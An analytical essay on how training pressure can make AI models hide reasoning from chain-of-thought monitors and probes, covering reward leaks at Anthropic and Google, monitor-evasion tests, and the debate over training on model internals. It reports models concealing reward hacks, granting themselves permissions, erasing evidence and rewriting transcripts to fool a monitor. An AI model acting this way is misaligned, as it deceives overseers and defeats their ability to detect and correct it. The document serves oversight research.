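which is over 99.9% for $p=0.08$ and $n=100$. But the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, and a 95% chance would have taken about 30,000 samples. Redwood also points out that the inspector would have had to know that exposed reasoning was a problem, and the confusion over Opus 4 suggests that not everyone did.

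Redwood suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training environments in parallel, any of which could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process for avoiding such mistakes would take a couple of person-weeks.

The immediate harm was probably small, since Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on chains of thought. Redwood takes this as a reason not to judge the company's other safety work by these errors. However, developers sometimes seed a new model's reasoning with an earlier model's, so later models could inherit some of the concealment even after the developer fixes the bug.

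### What a leak did to a Google model

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google measured the damage, and the figures come from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

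Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen, when it had probably risen.

The three figures measure different things, but together they give a rough picture of what changed. Of every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention 11. If hacking rose in line with the features of the solutions, those 100 had become 126 by the end, of which the model mentioned 80 and did not mention about 46. Unmentioned hacks therefore roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Most of the drop in wording probably came from the model writing less about each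 hack it mentioned.

A monitor that reads only the reasoning can't catch a hack that the reasoning leaves out, so its recall could be at most 89% at the start of the run and 64% at the end. Suppose it had reached those limits, half the answers were honest, and it wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. An answer it didn't flag would then have had about an 89% chance of being honest before the run, but only 72% after it. This sort of damage is easy to overlook because the monitor would still have been useful.

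Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view. That run was close to a control, so it is evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

Google's stated rule is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, but it uses what they find to fix faulty training environments. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that such uses don't seem to have put enough pressure on models to make monitoring much worse in practice. But monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, and Mowshowitz suggests indirect pressure as one of them.

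### How a penalty on answers changes the reasoning

A developer can fix every bug of this kind and still affect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this happens when the training program scores only the finished answer.

Suppose that a model reads a prompt $x$, writes reasoning $c$ and then gives an answer $y$. It earns a task reward $T$, minus a penalty $P$ if the answer looks bad. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update to the weights is

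$$(T-P)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\;+\;(T-P)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$$

The left-hand term makes the reasoning more or less likely, and the right-hand term does the same for the answer, given that reasoning. The penalty appears in the left-hand term even though nobody scored the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, so it escapes the penalty more often and training reinforces it. The right-hand term also affects the reasoning, because the same weights $\theta$ produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to make its answers look innocent may start to do the same with everything it writes.

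The paper proposes a remedy for each route. "Reward targeting" removes $P$ from the reasoning's term, so only the task reward shapes the reasoning directly. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so new habits in the answers can't spread to the reasoning through shared weights. Either remedy alone leaves the other route open.

The researchers tried this on three tasks, with results averaged over ten runs. The penalty always applied to the output only, and they then checked the reasoning for the same content:

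| Task | What the penalty targets | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a puzzle whose answer is reliably available only in the script that checks it | Talk of the checking script | The model still gets the answer but mentions the script less | No loss of mentions, and the reward stays high |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappears | Most of it returns, with the same reward |
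| Answer questions whose randomised answers are given away by a hint | Mentioning the hint | The model uses the hint but mentions it much less | Mentions return, but the reward falls almost to zero |

The polynomial task shows that a penalty on answers can greatly change how a model reasons, but it isn't really an example of concealment. The penalised behaviour is writing a certain expression, so reasoning without the expression doesn't contain the behaviour. The puzzle and the hint are stronger evidence of concealment, because the model couldn't have scored well without the information it stopped mentioning. On the hint task, each remedy also preserved the mentions when used alone, but it reduced the reward, so a developer can't count on either remedy to leave the reward intact.

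Leakage of this kind may matter more than Anthropic's bugs. Redwood Research's article includes a guess that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that the bugs aren't the main reason. On this view, Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its output, and sometimes thinks in its output, so ordinary training on outputs shapes both.

### Predicting which rewards do harm

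In some experiments that trained on chains of thought, models learned to conceal their reasoning, and in others they didn't. Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), offer a way to predict the result before training. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the final output, which determines what the model has to compute, and a part that depends only on the reasoning text, which determines what the model can write while computing it.

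The reasoning reward and the output reward are in conflict if text that earns a high reasoning reward can't also describe the computation that earns a high output reward. For example, if a model earns points by cheating on tests and loses points for writing about cheating, an honest description of its highest-scoring strategy lowers its reward, so its reasoning should become less informative. The rewards are orthogonal if the model can satisfy both and still describe what it is doing. A rule that all reasoning must be in capital letters is orthogonal, since the model can still write in capitals that it is about to cheat. The rewards are aligned if text that earns the reasoning reward requires computation that also improves the output, as when a grader rewards logically sound steps in a proof. Aligned rewards should make the reasoning more informative.

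Kaufmann and colleagues tested the predictions on two tasks, one where the model inserted a backdoor into code and one where it tracked a series of coin flips. One conflicting reward for the coin task penalised length, which pushed the model to abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. Monitoring collapsed under the conflicting rewards but not under the orthogonal or aligned ones. The conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, so some earlier experiments may have found no concealment because they stopped before the pressure was strong enough.

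From this, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that rewarding reasoning for being easy to read is probably close to orthogonal for most tasks, while penalising talk of reward hacking is in conflict wherever hacking earns reward. Google's accident fits that description. Anthropic's is harder to classify because it depends on how each environment's reward code responded to the reasoning.

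Developers can also remove a conflict by changing the task reward. After early users inside Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself extra permissions or took destructive shortcuts, the company added training environments that penalise such behaviour. These environments don't reward the model for completing a task, so behaving the same way more covertly earns it no reward.

The framework has two limits. It assumes that the written reasoning is informative to begin with and that the model does the important computation in it. It also requires the developer to know which behaviours the output reward favours, but a developer who knew every way to cheat the tests would fix them.

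### Controls for a reserved reading of internals

Anthropic's bugs arose in the software that passes information from a model's output to its reward, and a reserved probe score could leak through the same software. The safest design passes the reward code only a few permitted fields, such as the final answer and the test results. If the reward code instead receives the full episode record minus a few fields, any field added later is exposed by default.

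A developer who trains on one probe and reserves another has a harder job than one who keeps all internals out of training, because the first developer's reward has to depend on activations. One solution is to run the training probe in a separate program that passes on only its score. The reserved tools would run elsewhere, with no connection to the training program.

Access rules also have to cover data filters, the choice between versions of a model, and the AI agents that help to build training environments. Anthropic has some evidence on how much an agent could do with a monitor's explanations. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack would still have counted as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could make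 up to 50 edits over ten rounds and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks would no longer have counted as severe. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against the monitor, but the test would be more realistic if the monitor's output leaked into training.

#### Checking that the score never reaches a reward

Redwood Research suggests an automated check for chains of thought. A program takes a sample of episodes, alters the reasoning, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the reward changes. The equivalent for a reserved probe is to replace its score $s$ with a very different score $s'$ and confirm that

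$$R(x,y,s)=R(x,y,s')$$

for every prompt $x$ and answer $y$ in the sample. The replacement has to be extreme, because a penalty that applies only above a threshold won't react to a small change. For the same reason, the altered reasoning should include something a grader would object to, such as an explicit plan to cheat.

If the reward comes from a language model whose grades vary, the two sides will differ by chance, so the check has to compare averages. Suppose repeated grades of the same answer have a standard deviation of 1 point and exposure shifts the average grade by 0.1 points. Detecting that shift reliably would take about 1,600 pairs of grades. Testing every environment is also better than sampling episodes at random, because a rare environment may hardly appear in a random sample. Redwood adds that the end of training may deserve extra attention because it can have an outsized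 influence on behaviour.

This check detects only direct exposure. It would pass a reward based only on answers, even if that reward was changing the reasoning in the ways *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes. To detect indirect damage, developers have to measure how well the reserved tool works before and after training.

#### Acting on what the reserved tool finds

When fixing faults, Anthropic treats its monitoring and audits as a test set, and nobody trains against them or repeatedly adjusts a fix to satisfy them. When they reveal a problem, staff build a small fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. For subtler problems, Anthropic applies a fix only once it is confident it understands the cause. Its fixes for a tendency to attempt blackmail in tests took several months,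 and it has deliberately not tried to fix whistleblowing because it hasn't done the necessary analysis.

A developer with a reserved probe could use a flagged transcript to work out what the model did wrong, build an evaluation of that behaviour, and not use the probe again until the fix was finished.

#### Logs, disclosure and outside review

Logs let a developer measure a leak after discovering it. They should record exactly what the reward code received, and every use of a reserved tool along with its purpose. Old records helped Anthropic investigate a different kind of accident. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.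 Staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million stored transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

That was the second time METR's involvement had revealed an oversight at Anthropic. In both cases, an outsider's request made staff re-examine something they thought they understood. A reviewer of a reserved interpretability test could ask for the list of programs with access to it, a sample of reward inputs and the results of the automated check.

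Companies have begun to agree on what to publish about chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, recommends that developers publish tests of how far a model's reasoning can be monitored and, other things being equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice". The brief allows exceptions, for instance if research shows that supervising each step of a model's reasoning is worth some loss of monitorability. It does not recommend that companies publish the raw reasoning, since public attention might push them to tidy it up.

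Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and these could also cover leaks of interpretability readings into training. The most useful details would be the share of episodes affected, the kinds of task, the stage of training, and how well the reserved tool worked afterwards. Readers can't judge how much damage a leak did unless the tool has been tested since.

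### Where activations differ from text

The lessons about software and responsibility should apply almost unchanged to model internals, although a leak of internals into the reward inputs would be harder to spot. Someone reading 100 of these inputs will recognise a paragraph of reasoning, but may not notice that one of several unlabelled numbers is a probe's score.

Predictions about what a leak does to the model carry over less well from written reasoning to probes. Models learn to write from human text, in which words have settled meanings, whereas activations have none for a probe to rely on. The frozen probes in the Tübingen and Zurich experiment failed even though nothing rewarded the models for harmful answers, so there was no conflict of the kind that Kaufmann and colleagues describe. A developer who judged a leak harmless because the rewards didn't conflict could therefore be wrong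 about a probe.

Activations are more robust than written reasoning in another respect. A model can leave a thought out of its chain of thought and still act on it, as Google's did with its silent hacks, but it can't compute anything without activations, so the information may survive in a form that a refitted probe can read. Internals can also reveal what the text conceals. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that gave itself permission to edit a file, removed the evidence, and presented this as innocent tidying. Anthropic's tools showed representations of concealment, and one tool's output described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

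It is unclear whether a penalty on answers alone makes activations look more innocent, as it does with written reasoning. Training on answers changes activations, and frozen probes lose accuracy as a result, but this could be ordinary drift. Reward targeting, in which a developer edits the reward term for the written reasoning, has no obvious equivalent for activations, because they are part of the computation that produces the answer and any gradient from the answer passes through them. Researchers could test whether the penalty has an effect beyond drift by repeating the puzzle experiment with probes. They would train one group of models with the penalty on mentioning the script and another without it, then check whether a probe that detects reading the answer from the script loses more recall in the penalised group.

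## Deciding whether such research does more good than harm

Most of the evidence on how training damages probes comes from researchers who trained small models against them. Booth reports in *TIME* (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*) that some researchers consider training on internal signals taboo because it could leave people unable to monitor models. They worry that a method that works on a small model will be used to train a leading one.

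### Studying, selling and using

People who argue about this research often treat three acts as one. A researcher can train a small model on its internals to see what happens. A researcher or a company can publish or sell a method that works. And a developer can use the method to train a frontier model, one of the most capable models. Frontier use is the serious danger, because it matters little whether anyone can still audit a research model with 4 billion parameters. Studying, publishing or selling a method does harm mainly by making frontier use more likely, earlier or more careless.

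In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda guesses that people who oppose the research believe both that the methods would probably harm safety if developers used them and that research would probably lead developers to use them anyway. Someone who holds only one of these beliefs has little reason to object to an experiment. Nanda finds it hard to see how research in this area could be clearly harmful at present, and expects to learn something useful for safety even from work aimed purely at making models more capable.

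Critics often object to something narrower than the word "taboo" suggests. One replied to Nanda that the complaint was about a company planning to sell frontier developers help with training on internals. Someone who objects to selling and using this kind of training may still want the experiments done.

### The case for leaving it alone

Schoen supports the complaint about an inverted burden of proof with examples from training on written reasoning. Anthropic originally trained on its models' chains of thought, and OpenAI had to write a paper to make the case that this teaches concealment. Even after that, Schoen said, OpenAI kept using deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, without showing that it avoids the problem. Schoen therefore expects that if a technique based on model internals seemed to fix reward hacking, companies would use it even without a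 held-out detector they could trust.

This history supports only part of the argument. Developers did train first and check later, and some accidentally trained on written reasoning after deciding not to. But evidence of harm changed their policies. Google now avoids training directly against its monitors, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends similar restraint. If companies assume a method is harmless until someone shows otherwise, someone has to test it for harm. Schoen's point is a good reason to measure the damage a method does, and not to release the method before then.

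Critics also fear that a developer who makes a test unreliable by training on it will find it hard to restore. Restoring it looks more technically feasible than it did at the start of 2026, since refitted probes recovered most of what the original probes had lost in the small-model experiments. The developer could also train a new model without the method. But if the method made its models better, the developer would have to give up that improvement while competitors kept it. It would also need a good reason to go back, and the damaged test might not provide one.

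Commercial pressure makes this worse. Customers dislike coding models that cheat on tests, so a method that reduces cheating appeals even to a company with no interest in safety. One of Nanda's commenters thought developers already use all sorts of tasks in post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) and are short of feedback to train on. A probe gives them a new source of feedback that takes little compute to run.

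### The case against a taboo

Nanda mainly argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that common alignment methods reward answers that look good to a human or AI judge. Nanda says the current convention is that training on behaviour is fine, training on the chain of thought is bad, and nobody bothers to train on internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and calls this distinction an isolated demand for rigour.

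One can accept the comparison and reject both methods. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that training on human ratings is itself a terrible method, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves behind the problems that are hardest to notice. Schoen accepts training on behaviour but treats internals differently, because a developer who has trained on them has nothing further upstream to check. So Nanda's comparison shows that using a proxy can't be the whole objection, but it doesn't establish which proxies a developer can train on and safely lose as tests.

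The forbidden category is also broad. Nanda includes passing gradients through a probe, using its score as a reward, adding a steering vector, removing a concept, and doing any of these with regular refitting. The experiments found large differences between these methods. A blanket rule would also cover the brain-inspired design in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which is meant to keep the reward from corrupting what the detector reads.

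When Nanda wrote the post in February 2026, nobody knew how large most of the effects were. Nanda didn't know whether a researcher could refit a probe after training against a frozen one, how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients through it, or whether activation oracles would break too. By November, experiments on small models had answered the first two questions fairly well but had shown much less about oracles. If researchers had obeyed a taboo on such experiments, all three questions would have stayed open.

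Intuition is a poor substitute for such experiments and can overrate a method. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic tried to make a Mythos model less aggressive by suppressing its internal features for security risks and unsafe code. The model became more aggressive, because those features had been part of the thoughts that restrained it. The test used a finished model, but a developer who penalised the same features during training could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

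In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, McGrath warns that premature judgments can rule out solutions before anyone explores them. McGrath compares the field to genetic engineering, where some reasonable fears may turn out to be false and others may identify work people should avoid. McGrath's example of an overstated fear is that a model will always learn to fool a probe used in training. But Goodfire's hallucination method held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The example is fair, although McGrath concedes that naive versions fail in the way people feared.

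Booth also reports some evidence of a benefit. After Goodfire penalised models for opening a forbidden answer file in a numbers game, a follow-up experiment gave models chess problems. A penalised model looked at the answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 99% for a model that had not been penalised. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the technique could be a breakthrough, but its use would depend partly on whether the gains justify the human work of finding and interpreting the patterns.

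Two of Nanda's other arguments are weaker. One is that interpretability hasn't yet proved useful as a test, so there may be little to lose by training on it. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector and regards the uses in Anthropic's system cards as experimental. That described the tools reasonably well in early 2026, but developers who adopt a training method while the tests are poor may still be using it when the tests improve. The tests may also matter more by then because, as Booth notes, models can increasingly work things out without writing them down.

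Training for pure capabilities should do less harm to audits than training for safety. Nanda isn't worried about using a model's internals to stop it cluttering its code with error handling, or to help it adapt to a user's culture. Auditors are unlikely to use a probe for coding style to test for deception. However, when Tang and colleagues' steering runs targeted hallucination, they also changed how often models refused harmful requests, so choosing a harmless target doesn't guarantee that the side effects will be harmless.

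### How hard it would be to adopt

Much of Nanda's confidence depends on how hard it would be for frontier developers to change their highly optimised training software. Nanda expected that changing it to use model internals would be "such a massive pain" that nobody would do so without major gains and serious political will. If Nanda is right, research on small models produces knowledge at little risk.

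Commenters who disputed this had in mind a simple version, in which the developer runs the model as usual, applies a probe to the activations, and includes the score in the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be "only fairly annoying rather than very annoying". The software would have to apply the probe while the model writes, or process the finished text a second time, which takes extra compute. Nanda still expected resistance, because a failed training run is very expensive and engineers sensibly avoid added complexity. Regularly refitting the probe would be harder still, because it interrupts training with an unusual step.

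Another commenter estimated the work would take "at most a few days", with little risk of breaking anything because a probe uses very little memory and computing power. They didn't think regular refitting would be very difficult either. The reward models that already resemble probes also suggest the software problem is solvable.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how cautious companies are, and less about how long the programming takes. Caution is a weaker safeguard than an engineering obstacle, because companies will set it aside once a method offers enough benefit. Somewhat reassuringly, the easiest version to adopt, using a probe's score as a reward, generally did less damage in experiments than training with gradients through the probe. It can still do harm, as the drift in Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiments showed.

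### The argument over Goodfire

These questions became urgent in February 2026, when Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion and published its essay. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) quotes a partner at B Capital, which led the round, praising Goodfire for "unlocking the ability to truly steer what models learn". (The headline misstates the sum, but the text gives it correctly.) Goodfire also did separate work in science, and had recently used interpretability to find a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

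One critic on the forum LessWrong described Goodfire as a lab whose whole value proposition was to measure misalignment with interpretability and then train against the measurement, and expected this to make interpretability harder overall. Another defended "guess-and-check", the slow loop in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the recipe and train again. McGrath criticises this loop in the essay and wants to replace it with steering during training. The critic thought the loop was one of the best assurances anyone has that developers aren't optimising a model's internals to look good.

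McGrath replied that training on internals was one of several directions for Goodfire and not crucial to its profits. McGrath would endorse these techniques in a potentially risky setting, such as a frontier run, only after finding "a strong solution to the train/test issue", and would also want strong theoretical reasons to believe a method would keep working. McGrath committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence.

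The critic asked how Goodfire could keep that commitment while selling to leading AI companies, which openly aim to build self-improving AI. McGrath thought such sales highly unlikely because the companies would be terrible customers. There are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any could learn the technique and then do without Goodfire. Nanda independently reached a similar view, guessing that a frontier developer wouldn't pay much more than it would cost to rediscover the work, probably less than $25 million.

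McGrath declined to promise that Goodfire would have no such customers. His reasons were that Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring finished models, which seemed almost certainly benign, or modest improvements such as fewer hallucinations. And if Goodfire ever found a training method that met its conditions, the method would be worthless for safety unless developers used it on the models that mattered. This last reason is serious, because a permanent ban would defeat the purpose of the research. But without that promise, Goodfire is left to judge whether its own product has met the conditions.

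Both sides changed their positions. The critic ended up "substantially in favor" of research into how large the effects are, and somewhat less worried about frontier sales. The critic still didn't think Goodfire was the best organisation to do that research, partly because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath called this criticism fair and said the agreements were no longer in the company's default paperwork. The critic was also still puzzled about how investors expected to make money, and predicted that the usual route into frontier training would be a partnership followed by an acquisition.

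### From a private beta to OpenAI's training runs

In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and showed it reproducing the company's method for reducing hallucinations with probe rewards. People on social media accused Goodfire of building the most forbidden technique. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* responds to this criticism and argues that the label should apply only when a developer breaks certain conditions.

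For such research to do more good than harm, developers must above all keep some measures of alignment out of training, and these must not be closely correlated with the measures they train on. Developers therefore need to know the correlation before they train, but researchers have only begun to measure it. One commenter argued that training on one good method may be worthwhile if others are still held out, but that an irresponsible developer could train on all of them.

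This is a better rule than a blanket ban, but it depends on evidence that can change. The post relies heavily on *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which a probe penalty caused no more representation drift than ordinary reinforcement learning. According to the post, that result might not hold on tasks where honest solutions are harder to find, and Wong and colleagues found extra drift on difficult programming problems.

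Goodfire was also developing the monitoring business that McGrath had mentioned. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Such a product is less clearly separate from training than McGrath's answer implied, because a customer who has a probe's score can add it to a training reward. To prevent this, a seller would have to restrict how customers use the tool as well as which tools they can buy.

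On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's assignment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is to monitor training runs, debug models and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

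Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and says nobody has defined the promised "deep access". Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work but is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability.

The announced assignment doesn't mention putting Goodfire's readings into a reward or a loss, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI trains on model internals. But researchers who change a training run in response to Goodfire's findings are using interpretability as a validation set, so the assignment isn't a held-out test.

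The news is also relevant to the February predictions. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. No acquisition followed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of the report, Goodfire's management thought staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run.

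The critic was right that a frontier developer would want a partnership and consider buying the company. The $5 billion suggests that frontier developers value interpretability more than the February discussion assumed, though it doesn't refute Nanda's estimate of $25 million, which was for a training technique rather than a whole company. Their interest seems to have begun with diagnosis. A company that already has the tools and staff for diagnosis would find it easier to start training on the readings.

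### A rough sum

An invented calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose that research raises the chance that somebody finds a safe method from 5% to 15%, and that a safe method is worth 10 units. It also raises the chance that a developer uses such methods carelessly from 20% to 25%, which would cost 15 units. The net value is

$$10\times(0.15-0.05)-15\times(0.25-0.20)=1-0.75=0.25$$

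so the research is worth doing. If it raises the chance of careless use to 30% instead, the second term doubles to 1.5 and the result is a loss of 0.5. The break-even point is just under 27%. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a few percentage points, which is one reason why sensible people disagree about the total.

It helps to calculate the effects of private study and publication separately. Suppose that private experiments on small models achieve part of the gain without affecting careless use, and that publication accounts for the rest. In the last column, the row for private study shows the change from no research, and the other rows show the change from private study.

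| What researchers do | Chance of a safe method | Chance of careless use | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 5% | 20% | |
| Study small models privately | 9% | 20% | +0.40 |
| Also publish the method alone | 15% | 25% | −0.15 |
| Also publish the method with tests of the damage | 15% | 21% | +0.45 |

In the third row, the programme as a whole comes out 0.25 ahead, but publishing the method was a mistake. In the last row, publication is the most valuable step because readers learn both how the method works and what it breaks. Research could even reduce careless use below 20%, and OpenAI's paper on chains of thought may have similarly reduced careless training on written reasoning.

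The calculation leaves out a lot. The two outcomes aren't independent, since a developer with a safe method has less reason to use a careless one, and a safe method does no good if no developer adopts it. But the split suggests that anyone running such a project can influence whether it does more good than harm, mainly through what they release and when.

### What one project can do

Researchers have already adopted some precautions, at least in part. Others are only proposals.

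| Practice | What people already do | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the behaviour | Goodfire started with hallucination | Leaving deception alone until reserved tests survive easier cases |
| Limiting model size | Goodfire's November experiments stop at 32 billion parameters | Repeating the damage tests at each larger size |
| Stopping rules | McGrath has a condition for frontier use, but with no number in it | A fixed limit on lost recall, set before training |
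| Publishing failures | Fel and colleagues report where the original probe stops working, and release code | Publishing the algorithms that select what a model learns |
| Staged release | Silico began as a private beta | Making each stage depend on tests of the reserved tools |
| Customer conditions | McGrath declined to exclude frontier developers | Contracts that require a reserved test |
| Independent evaluation | Outside groups test published methods | An outside check of any frontier run that trains on internals |

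Hallucination is a fairly safe behaviour to start with, because an auditor can check a fact without examining the model's internals. Reward hacking is more useful to study but riskier to train on, since Nanda suspects that training against it could make deception in general harder to detect.

Experimenting on small models limits the harm from a mistake, but the results may not hold for larger ones. Booth reports that Goodfire has tested its November technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Its researchers are betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the probes better. But larger models might also learn subtler ways to evade the probes.

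The kind of model matters too. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found the same strong dependence on training recipes as *AuditBench*. A project that tries only one recipe could conclude that a method is safe only because its organism happened to be easy to read. Open models help because other researchers can repeat the work with different recipes. Ai2, a research institute, releases its training data and code along with its models. In September, it described how Goodfire had used these models to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes.

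A stopping rule needs a numerical threshold, because a team with a promising method can always find a reason to continue. The team might decide in advance to stop if a refitted probe's recall falls more than 10 percentage points below that of a control run.

Publishing failures lets others check the work independently, and Fel and colleagues call for a science of interpretability-based training that is as rigorous as its methods are powerful. The exception is Goodfire's selection algorithms, which remain secret even though they are the ones for which outsiders most need evidence.

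Contracts could serve some of the same purposes. A seller could require customers to keep certain tools out of training, save a version of the model from before the training, and report any loss of recall. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes going further by requiring developers to release the older version as widely as the new one. Outsiders could then compare the two, but the developer would have to keep a second model in service, and offering an older version with a known fault might be dangerous.

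An outside evaluator would need to know whether the developer had used the model's internals in training, so it would need training code and records as well as access to the model. Goodfire is badly placed to do this at OpenAI because it would be judging the kind of method it sells. Apollo Research is a better candidate. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI will give Apollo records of training interventions. He says Apollo's assessment covers whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such subversion.

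The terms may still be too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to have them. Apollo is one of the two, but it needs OpenAI's involvement before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge.
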